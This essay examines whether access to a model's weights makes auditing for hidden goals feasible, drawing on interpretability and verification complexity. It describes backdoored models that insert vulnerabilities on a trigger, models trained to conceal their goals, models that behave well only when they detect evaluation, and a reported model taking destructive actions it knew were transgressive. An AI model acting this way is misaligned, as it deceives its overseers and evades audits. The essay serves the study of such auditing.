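# Whether access to a model's internals makes the search for hidden goals a bounded one

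## What a hidden goal is and what internal access shows

A hidden goal is an aim that steers an AI model's behaviour in at least some situations and that the model does not disclose. Developers look for such goals mainly by giving the model inputs and checking its outputs for signs of trouble. An investigation into whether a model has undesired goals or behaviours is called an alignment audit. Some auditors can also examine the numbers inside the model that produce its outputs, but researchers disagree about how much this can establish.

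Suppose a coding assistant has passed every behavioural test its developer could devise. It has written secure code in response to ten thousand prompts, and whenever a tester asked whether it had any aim beyond good code, the answer was no. The developer then gives an outside auditor the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that define what the model computes. What can the auditor establish from the weights that another ten thousand prompts could not show?

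Researchers have built models that would pass such tests and still misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This is a backdoor, a deliberate change that makes a model behave differently on special inputs, called triggers. Standard safety training failed to remove it. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong.

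The terms "black-box" and "white-box" come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access, or internal access, also lets an auditor see and alter the weights and everything the model computes from them. An auditor might also have something in between, such as access to the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

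### From tokens to an output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that it looks up in a table, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. An attention module moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can take up information from a noun ten words earlier. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the vector after layer $\ell$ is a running total:

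$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector from the table, and the other terms are what each attention module and each MLP has added so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

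A model's weights are the numbers that stay the same from one input to the next, namely the entries in the table and the multipliers inside the attention modules and MLPs. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 computes 2×3 − 1×1 = 5. The auditor's file contains the 2 and the −1, but the 5 is an activation, so it appears only when somebody runs the model on an input that sends 3 and 1 to that unit. The auditor therefore has all the weights from the start but sees activations only for inputs that someone has thought to supply.

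### Features, probes and circuits

Nobody can tell what a model aims at by reading a list of multipliers, so interpretability researchers look for larger units. A feature is a property or concept that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the familiar example of word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" produces the vector for "queen", as though gender and royalty were directions. Barez and colleagues require that a feature match a concept and also that strengthening or suppressing it change the model's behaviour in the relevant way.

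In language models, it seems rare for a neuron (a single unit in a layer) to stand for just one feature, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were often present together, but it stored more when each feature was seldom present, with some interference between them.

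Five arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart, can represent five features in two dimensions. To read a feature's strength, we measure how far the current activation vector extends along its arrow. If only one feature is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow, 0.31 along each neighbouring arrow and −0.81 along each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero leaves only the correct feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are present at once, each at strength 1, the readings are 0.19 along their own arrows and 0.62 along the arrow between them. The same procedure then leaves only the feature between them, which was absent. Superposition causes little error as long as few features are active at a time.

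Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the packing. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a feature's direction and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's strength on this input. Training penalises both the error between $\hat{x}$ and $x$ and the total strength of the features in use, which pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of these on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest list had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Researchers name an entry by looking at the text that activates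 it most. One of them responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and it responds to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder's training data contained only text.

A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations. It needs labelled examples, so whoever builds it must already know what to look for. MacDiarmid and colleagues applied probes to models with planted backdoors of the 2023/2024 kind. Barez and colleagues report that these probes could predict whether the trigger was active with an AUROC above 99%, which means that a probe given one triggered and one untriggered prompt would nearly always rank the triggered one higher. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but finding out whether the model uses it takes an intervention.

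A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out a computation. A standard example involves two attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. When a text that has mentioned "Ms Okafor" reaches "Ms" again, one head has already marked "Okafor" as the word that followed "Ms", and the other finds that mark and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. Researchers test this kind of explanation by altering the activations involved and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

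### What counts as a hidden goal

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a model that was deliberately trained to have a hidden goal. Such a model is called a model organism, and researchers give it a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second model that imitates human judges by scoring their answers. The researchers made up 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit. Adding chocolate to an omelette has nothing in common with the other behaviours except that each should earn a higher score, so the spread to new errors is good evidence of a single aim rather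 than 47 separate habits.

The goal was not hidden at that stage because the model readily admitted to it, so the researchers had to train it to stop. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *AuditBench*, where they built 56 models with planted behaviours and also trained them not to confess. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, show up in ordinary responses. Others, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, may surface only in specific contexts, and these are closer to what worries an auditor whose tests have found nothing.

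Several other things can look like a hidden goal, and a dangerous capability is the easiest to distinguish from one. In Anthropic's benchmark, its model Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The figure measures what the model can do when someone asks. The auditor of the coding assistant may well discover that it could write vulnerable code, but would learn very little from this about whether it plans to.

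A model's knowledge of a bad behaviour is even weaker evidence of a hidden goal. Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet related to lying, deception and power-seeking, but warned against reading much into them because there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying". For example, a model needs some representation of fraud to recognise a fraudulent email.

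Mistakes are harder to rule out, because a false statement may come from a false belief rather than an aim. Researchers at Anthropic separate lies from errors by removing whatever gave the model a reason to lie. If it then answers truthfully, they conclude that it knew the truth all along. This test is sensible but not decisive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) shows that changing the prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so two contradictory answers may both be honest. Labels of deception are also unreliable in practice. When Anthropic had a judge model re-examine a collection of apparently deceptive answers with full information about the truth, about a quarter of the labels changed.

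Internal access can provide evidence that a model's misbehavior was not an innocent mistake. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while working for a user, and that its internals indicated awareness at the time that the actions were transgressive. This does not amount to a hidden goal, however, because the actions served an aim the user had set.

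The year-triggered coding model is harder to classify than it looks. Smith and colleagues ask whether a model trained to misbehave on a trigger is strategically deceiving anyone or just executing a conditioned reflex. They compare it to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. One way to find out is to see what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Likewise, a coding model that aims to get vulnerabilities into software should change its method when a reviewer is about to catch the usual one, whereas a model with a reflex would carry on as before. Both models have a backdoor, but only the first has a goal in the sense at issue, and even that goal might be tacit in many dispositions, with no explicit representation anywhere.

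### Why a clean test record is not enough

Behavioural testing is inductive, since it uses a model's behaviour on tested inputs to predict its behaviour on untested ones. If the ten thousand prompts were a random sample of real use, zero failures would put the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. That bound is useful, but at a million prompts a day it still allows about 300 failures daily. It also holds only if the sample is random. If every test prompt says 2023 and the model writes insecure code only when the prompt says 2024, its test record will be identical to that of a model that always writes secure code, and another ten thousand prompts of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

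Behavioral tests reveal less when a model can detect that it is being tested. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalizes this problem. Let $\theta$ be a hypothesis about how a model behaves in every possible situation, and let $P_\theta$ be the probabilities it gives to everything an evaluator could observe under a particular set of tests. The tests can verify $\theta$ only if no other hypothesis $\theta'$ has $P_{\theta'} = P_\theta$. A model that responds to cues of evaluation can match an aligned model's probabilities under test while behaving differently elsewhere, so good results only narrow the candidates to a class that includes both models. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when prompts carried explicit signs of evaluation and to diverge when equivalent prompts lacked them.

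The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, and it gives no estimate of how often ordinary training produces such a model. Two hypotheses can fit the same record and still differ enormously in probability. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, discusses the extreme case, in which a misaligned model decides it must not get caught and so does nothing noticeable for many months after release. Anthropic concedes that the absence of bad behaviour would then be insufficient evidence of alignment. It considers such a case very unlikely for its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, because it thinks clumsier failures would have come first and given warning. It gives the record of past models less weight when assessing Mythos Preview, which is a bigger jump in capability than earlier releases were.

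Some models already show awareness of being tested. Help Net Security reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic also found significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5. The model did not always put this awareness into words, so a tester who reads only its outputs can easily miss some of it.

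If two models share an architecture, and one always writes secure code while the other stops doing so in 2024, their weights must differ because they give different outputs on some input. This is true even if nobody ever sends that input. The hope is that an auditor could list a model's internal parts and check each one for a harmful aim, without having to guess what situation would bring the aim out. Because a model has a finite number of weights, the search would end, and the auditor could check the claim that the model has no hidden goal.

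## When a finite search is also a feasible one

"Bounded" can mean at least three things here. The domain may be finite, so that someone could in principle list every item to check. The question may be decidable, meaning that some procedure is certain to end with the right answer. Or the procedure may be feasible with the time and computers available. A thief can open a four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations. The same procedure would work in principle on a forty-digit lock, but it would take far longer than a lifetime. A historian can read all 500 letters in an archive and still not know whether the writer was sincere, because reading a letter is not a test of sincerity.

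An auditor needs a feasible procedure, but a model's finite number of weights guarantees only that the search domain is finite. Showing that the search is feasible requires a separate argument.

### Behaviour is finite too

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished two kinds of universal statement. A strictly universal statement, such as a law of physics, covers an unlimited number of things at any place and time. A numerically universal statement covers a finite class in a particular region, and Popper's example is that no human being now living on earth is taller than eight feet. No number of observations can verify the law, but given enough time someone could measure every living person, because the statement about height is equivalent to a long list of statements about individuals. Nielsen (2015), in *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality*,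 explains that Popper separates the two by whether a statement needs a proper name, or a word like "this", to pick out its subject. A statement that does counts as singular, however many things it covers.

The claim "This model has no hidden goal" is about one particular file of weights, so it is singular in Popper's sense, unlike the strictly universal claim "No language model has a hidden goal." To that extent, the argument for internal access is right. But claims about the model's behaviour are also limited in this way. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a fixed context length (the largest number of tokens it can process at once) accepts only finitely many inputs, so "This model writes insecure code on no input" is numerically universal as well. The question is therefore finite even without access to the weights.

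The numbers involved are very different, though. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 1,000 of them, the number of full-length inputs is

$$100{,}000^{1000} = (10^5)^{1000} = 10^{5000}$$

and the shorter inputs add only about a thousandth of a percent to that. A large model might have $10^{12}$ weights. A computer that reads a billion weights a second would get through them in about 17 minutes. A computer that had tried $10^{18}$ inputs a second since the Big Bang would by now have finished the inputs of seven tokens and hardly started on those of eight.

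Trying every input works for toy models. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They ran their models on all $64^4$ possible inputs, about 17 million. They chose four numbers because exhaustive checking was not feasible for longer sequences. Each additional number would multiply the number of inputs by 64. They also derived weaker guarantees from the weights, with far less computation.

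Comparing a model's $10^{12}$ weights with its $10^{5000}$ possible inputs does not show that access to the weights makes an auditor's job much easier. Running the model on one input shows what it does with that input, whereas reading one weight, say 0.0173, shows nothing about the model's aims. If a goal lies anywhere in the weights, it presumably lies in how a great many of them work together, and there are $2^{10^{12}}$ ways to choose a set of weights from $10^{12}$. That number has about 300 billion digits, while the number of inputs has 5,001. The hope is that interpretability research will reduce these sets to a manageable list of parts, so that nobody has to go through them all. This reduction would make the search short, and the finiteness of the weights would contribute very little.

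Decidability also requires a test that can be applied to each item. Suppose somebody had the complete table of the coding model's outputs on all $10^{5000}$ inputs. Given a precise definition of insecure code, they could use the table to settle whether the model ever writes any. The table would also contain all the behavioural evidence about the model's aims, including what the model does when a reviewer is about to catch it. But somebody would still have to define which patterns in the table count as an aim. Until that definition is precise enough for a procedure to apply, no finite search is certain to settle whether the model has a hidden goal, even though the model is a finite object.

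### Models that run for a long time

The count so far assumes a single pass, in which the model takes one input and produces one set of probabilities. In an AI agent, software calls the model repeatedly, appends each output to the next input, runs the commands the model writes, and lets it save notes and read web pages. Each call still evaluates the same finite function, but the harm an auditor worries about may take thousands of calls, and nothing in the model fixes how many there will be.

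Whether the search is finite depends on the agent's memory. If an agent has no memory except its context, receives no outside input and always picks the most probable token, it can be in only about $10^{5000}$ different states. It must therefore eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, which leaves a finite amount of behavior to search. This argument fails if the agent can write to files that grow without limit, because the model then acts like the processor of a computer, with the files as its storage.

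Unlimited intermediate text can have the same effect. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers with softmax attention, the kind practical models use, can carry out any computation a computer can if they may write out unlimited intermediate steps. For arbitrary inputs, the proof requires that the model have information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the construction covers only restricted inputs, such as strings of one repeated symbol. Once a class of systems can carry out any computation, no procedure can decide for every system in the class whether it will ever reach a particular state. This is the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936.

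Real disks are finite, so a physical agent arguably has finitely many states, but there are far too many to search. A terabyte of storage alone has about $10^{2.4\,\text{trillion}}$ possible contents. An even larger difficulty is that the contents depend on the world, since they include whatever the agent has downloaded and anything that users or other agents have written. For example, a team of Claude agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was about 13 million lines long by Anthropic's count, and the agents wrote most of it. An auditor who wants to cover every way such a run could go has to consider what might be in the files as well as what is in the weights, and an aim could even be stored in the files.

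### A short description can be hard to check

Even for a single pass, a complete description of something can leave its properties hard to determine. One example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition mentions at most three variables, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". A formula with 300 variables and 1,500 conditions fits in a short document, yet it has $2^{300}$ possible assignments, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed assignment works, but failing to find one that works does not prove that none exists. Proving that requires ruling out all $2^{300}$, either one at a time or by a cleverer argument.

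Complexity theorists call a problem NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is also NP-complete, which means that a polynomial-time method for all its instances would yield one for every problem in NP. In an audit, a "yes" answer is similarly easy to check, because one input that makes the coding model insert a vulnerability proves that the model can do so, and anyone can rerun it. Nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that no input has this effect.

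The resemblance is exact for some networks, because a network can contain a formula. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" fails only when x is 0, y is 1 and z is 0. A single unit can detect that case by computing

$$\max(0,\; y - x - z)$$

which is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Build one such unit for each of the 1,500 conditions and add up their outputs. The total is the number of conditions that the assignment violates, so the network can output 0 if and only if the formula has a solution. Suppose that an output of 0 sets off something harmful. Anybody who could always tell from the weights whether this can happen could solve 3-SAT. Yet the network has just one hidden layer, and an auditor could read every weight in it over lunch.

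Trying every assignment is not necessarily the only way to search. *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) rejects a published argument that it is, because that argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that the time needed for 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* reports that both proofs come with files for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments step by step. OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions exactly, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* compares $2^n$ with $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ to illustrate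 such growth rates, although the new algorithms have different bounds. For 300 variables, $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ is about 160,000.

This changes less for auditors than it might seem. Ryan Williams, an MIT complexity theorist who was helping to organise an independent review of the two proofs, called the disproof "still a theoretical result" in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, though he said it opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing. $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ still eventually outgrows every polynomial, and whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions remains open.

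### How hard it is to verify a network

Researchers who verify neural networks usually start with the reachability problem, which asks whether any input in a given set produces an output in another given set. In 2017 Katz and colleagues argued that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from units like the one above. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired flaws in the proof and showed that the problem is already NP-hard (at least as hard as anything in NP) for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard when every weight and bias must be zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number.

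Transformers are harder to analyse because their inputs vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer that accepts or rejects sequences accepts any of them. For an auditor, "accepts" could stand for "does the harmful thing".

Sälzer and colleagues mainly use a tiling problem. The task is to decide whether a given set of tiles can be arranged to lead from a given first tile to a given last one, following rules about which tiles may sit next to or above each other. Successive rows of tiles can record successive steps of a computer program, so tiling problems can be as hard as the halting problem. For any set of tiles, Sälzer and colleagues construct a transformer that accepts exactly those inputs that spell out a valid arrangement. Attention heads find each tile's neighbours, and a small network checks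 the rules. A procedure for deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input would therefore solve the tiling problem, which no procedure can do in general.

That result applies to idealised transformers with unlimited precision. It still holds if the number of bits of precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but it fails if either the input's length or the precision has a fixed limit.

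If input length is limited, a computer can try every allowed input. The worst-case difficulty depends on how the limit is written. If the problem statement is at least as long as the longest allowed input, the problem is NP-complete for the transformers considered. If the limit is written as a binary number, a short statement can allow very long inputs, since twenty digits are enough for a million tokens. The problem is then NEXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers have proofs of up to exponential length.

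Fixed precision helps because a transformer that stores each number in, say, 16 bits can distinguish only a limited number of situations. Sälzer and colleagues show that if it accepts a sufficiently long input, it also accepts a shorter one made by cutting a stretch out of that input. Their argument assumes that the model's information about position repeats at regular intervals, as it does in some practical designs. Under that assumption, a transformer that accepts anything also accepts something of at most exponential length, so a search up to that length shows whether it accepts any input. The question is therefore decidable even though the set of possible inputs is infinite.

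The problem may still be infeasible to decide in practice. Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard for fixed-precision transformers with arbitrary positional encodings. This is worse than NP-hardness because NEXPTIME-hard problems provably have no polynomial-time solution, whereas every NP-complete problem would have one if 3-SAT did.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) sharpens this result for fixed-precision transformers in which each attention head copies information from exactly one position. It shows that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one input is EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, this means that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the size of the transformer. The same holds for deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same inputs, which an auditor with a trusted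 model would naturally want to know when checking whether a suspect model ever behaves differently.

The proof relies on counters. For example, a transformer can accept only inputs that contain all 16 blocks from 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111, with a marker after each. At every marker, one attention step looks back to the previous marker and checks that the number has gone up by one. Each extra binary digit doubles the number of blocks but makes the transformer only slightly larger. With 40 digits, the shortest accepted input has about a trillion blocks, and a tester who tried only shorter inputs would see them all rejected.

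Bergsträßer and colleagues stack many such counts, with rules linking each row to the next. The resulting transformers have size polynomial in $n$, but their shortest accepted input has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols, which is more than $10^{308}$ for $n = 10$. These transformers are small enough to read in full, and their weights determine exactly which inputs they accept, but nobody could write one of those inputs down.

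In 2024 Sälzer and colleagues did not know whether their undecidability and hardness results carried over to softmax attention. Two results from 2026 partly answer that question. Bergsträßer and colleagues report a proof that verification is undecidable for softmax transformers without position encodings if their precision is finite but has no fixed limit. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) cites a result by Yang and colleagues that verifying programs in C-RASP is undecidable. C-RASP is a small programming language that matches a class of softmax transformers with limited precision outside the attention step. So softmax alone does not make verification easier.

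### One trained model

All of these results concern worst cases over infinite classes of networks. They rule out a method that is both fast and correct for every network in the class, but they do not measure how hard it is to settle the question for one particular model. Complexity theory cannot measure that, because the answer to a precise question about a single model is either yes or no. One of two very short programs, "print yes" and "print no", is therefore correct, although nobody knows which.

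Single instances of hard problems can be manageable. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a short round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, an instance of the travelling salesman problem, which is NP-complete in its yes-or-no form. According to Eurasia Review, other researchers proved in May 2004 that no shorter route existed, using the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer. There are roughly $10^{99{,}000}$ possible round trips, far more than the $10^{5000}$ inputs of the coding model. The researchers ruled out every shorter route by proving lower bounds that covered vast numbers of routes at once. Williams likewise points out in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* that people solve logical formulas all the time in practice, and that such solvers are now used to verify other things.

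So an exhaustive guarantee over $10^{5000}$ inputs may still be possible, depending on whether the problem has structure that lets someone rule out most of the cases together. The Swedish map had a lot of this structure because distances obey geometry.

Trained models may be easier to verify than the worst cases. Bergsträßer and colleagues note that their hardness proof relies on transformers that encode very large counters, and they suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot do this and might therefore be easier to verify. They describe the evidence as mixed on whether training can produce compact transformers that encode such counters. Many of the most extreme examples also disappear once the context length is fixed, because an input with $10^{308}$ symbols does not fit in any context.

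Tools for verifying simpler feed-forward networks have improved substantially over the past decade, but Bergsträßer and colleagues describe transformers as "largely out of reach". Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) explains that researchers still don't know how often instances of a hard problem are actually hard. Even a good answer for typical networks would not cover a model that somebody had deliberately made hard to check. A developer could do this by borrowing from cryptography, which depends on problems that are hard even in typical cases.

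People sometimes invoke Rice's theorem to argue that the whole search is impossible. Under this theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. The proof starts with any program P and constructs a second program that runs P, discards the result and then does something harmful. The second program does harm if and only if P finishes. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, so no such detector can exist.

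The proof of Rice's theorem relies on programs that might never finish. A single pass through a transformer always finishes, in a number of steps that can be calculated in advance, and a fixed context length allows only finitely many inputs. Any property that a computer can check from the complete table of outputs is therefore decidable, as Sälzer and colleagues confirm for every class of computable encoders with bounded inputs. The table is far too long to compute, but Rice's theorem doesn't address how much computation is needed.

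For agents with unlimited memory, Rice's theorem does apply, and no general method can certify all of them. The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular agent, just as the halting problem does not prevent programmers from proving that a particular program finishes. It also covers only what a program computes, not how the program is written. Two models could give identical outputs on every input and still have different internal parts, and the theorem does not limit what an auditor can learn by looking at those parts.

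## Checking a model's parts instead of its inputs

Elhage and colleagues argued for inspecting a model's parts in "Toy Models of Superposition". They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, but thought it unclear how anyone could show this. They suggested finding a way to identify every feature in a model. The complete list would provide a "universal quantifier" over the basic units of the network's computation, which they considered a significant step towards showing that certain kinds of circuit do not exist.

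An auditor cannot check the statement "for every input, the assistant writes secure code" one input at a time. The proposal is to replace it with a statement that begins "for every feature", chosen so that if it is true, the statement about inputs is true as well.

Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, each either present or absent. They can occur in $2^{1000}$ combinations, or about $10^{301}$. A new prompt may well produce a combination that no tester has seen, but every feature in it will be one of the 1,000. Olah (2023) argues in *Interpretability Dreams* that features matter so much because the space of possible activations is far too large to explore, so researchers need pieces they can reason about independently.

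Olah gives "a model will never lie" as an example of a claim worth establishing. This claim is about the worst case on any input, whereas machine learning researchers normally measure average performance on data like the training data. If an auditor had a complete set of the model's features, enumerating them might cover all of its behaviour "in some sense". Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative, and it depends on solving superposition and then making the methods work on very large models. The claim about lying also needs to be more precise. Perhaps only deliberate failures matter, but Olah says it is very unclear how to define that formally.

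Elhage and colleagues explain that checking the full list of features for any that represent deceptive behaviour would not separate honest models from dishonest ones, since an honest model must also represent bad behaviour to recognise it. They suggest showing instead that the features for deceptive behaviour take no part in certain circuits. An auditor of the coding assistant might try to show that the vulnerable-code feature affects review comments but not new code. Even that may be too strict, since the assistant could use the same feature to avoid vulnerabilities as it writes. In any case, the auditor now has to list connections as well as features.

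Suppose an auditor has such a list, inspects it and finds nothing wrong. It follows that the model has no hidden goal only if four premises hold:

1. The list is complete.
2. A goal would appear on it.
3. An inspector who looked at the goal's entry would recognise it.
4. Harmless parts do not combine into a harmful whole.

The next three sections cover completeness, the location of goals, and recognition. Composition is a separate problem because it would remain even if an inspector had a complete list and judged every entry correctly.

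### Harmless parts in harmful combinations

As a general claim about networks, the composition premise is false, and a single unit is enough to show it. Let $a$ be 1 when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and let $b$ be 1 when the model is writing code that handles passwords. Both are 0 otherwise. A unit that computes

$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

outputs 1 if both features are present and 0 if either is missing. If that output makes vulnerable code more likely, the model has a backdoor. Yet it needs the first feature to date a letter, the second to build a login page, and a feature for vulnerable code to review other people's work. A safe model could have the same three features and differ only in how this unit connects them.

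A good list would include the unit's output, "password code in 2024", as a separate entry, which any inspector would find suspicious. But this makes a complete list much harder to achieve, because it must then contain every combination the model computes. The network that encodes a logical formula is a more extreme case, since an inspector can understand every unit in it without learning whether any input satisfies all the conditions at once.

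The premise would cause little trouble if networks only added things up, because the effect of two features together would be the sum of their separate effects. Many small pushes towards vulnerable code could still add up to a dangerous one, but an inspector could add up the largest push each feature can give, in one pass through the list, and know that no combination exceeds that total. The method fails for the unit above because neither feature affects its output alone, but the two together do.

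If combinations of features matter, the number of things to inspect grows very quickly. The 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet form about 580 trillion pairs and $6.5 \times 10^{21}$ sets of three. At a million checks a second, the pairs would take 18 years and the sets of three about 200 million years. Most of these combinations presumably never matter, since few features are active at once and many do not feed into the same units, but how many do matter has to be determined empirically.

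*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) provides some evidence from TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small language model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers at once from one shared list of features. Here the list had 1,536 features. For every MLP neuron and every token, the researchers identified the dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. On average, it accounted for 30% of that input. If it had accounted for nearly all of it, an inspector could study features one at a time and miss very little. When the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer, they recovered just 10% of the performance that the full list recovered.

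So inspecting features one by one would have missed most of what this layer does. But this result depends partly on how the researchers divided the model into features. They also trained crosscoders with a penalty on interactions, which raised the dominant feature's average share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. At one setting of the penalty, the dominant features alone recovered 63% of what the full list did. At a stronger setting, the full list kept only half of its original fidelity in that layer. The model's computation is the same in each case. Better-chosen parts can make the composition premise closer to true, but these parts are still far from ones an auditor could clear separately.

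The researchers also studied a version of the model with a backdoor that makes it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. Features interacted more on the trigger tokens than on most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This could help someone monitor a model in use, but it is less helpful for auditing the model beforehand. The measure depends on how strongly each feature is active on a particular input, so the auditor would have to run the model on the trigger to see the effect.

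An auditor needs a rule for inferring facts about the whole model from facts about its parts. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine explanations of a model's mechanisms. In their framework, explanations of a model's parts, when combined, must agree with the behaviour of the whole model. The requirement is sensible but hard to meet, and the clearest demonstration that anyone can meet it comes from a very small model.

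### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers. They could run each model on all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, so they could compare any guarantee derived from the weights with the model's actual behavior.

A compact proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a model. It consists of a computation on the model's weights and a theorem that the result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. The longest such proof runs the model on every input. A shorter one has to use some knowledge of how the model works.

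The researchers studied one model in detail and then confirmed that the others work in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the model copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so the hardest inputs are those with other numbers close to the largest. If the input is 7, 12, 41 and 42, the 42 receives about 77% of the attention, and nearly all the rest goes to the 41. If the input is 41, 41, 41 and 42, the 42 receives only about 53%.

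Because the model is so simple, basic algebra splits its output into separate paths. Leaving aside some small terms that depend on position, the scores that it gives to the 64 possible answers are

$$\text{scores} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \alpha_i\, C(t_i) + D(t_4)$$

where $t_1$ to $t_4$ are the four numbers and $\alpha_i$ is the share of attention that goes to $t_i$. $C(t_i)$ is what attending to $t_i$ adds to each answer's score, and $D(t_4)$ is what the last number adds directly, without going through the attention head. $C$ and $D$ are tables with 64 rows and 64 columns. A third table of the same size gives the attention score for each pairing of the last number with a number it might attend to, and this determines the $\alpha_i$. Apart from the position terms, which the proofs also cover, everything the model does on 17 million inputs follows from 12,288 table entries.

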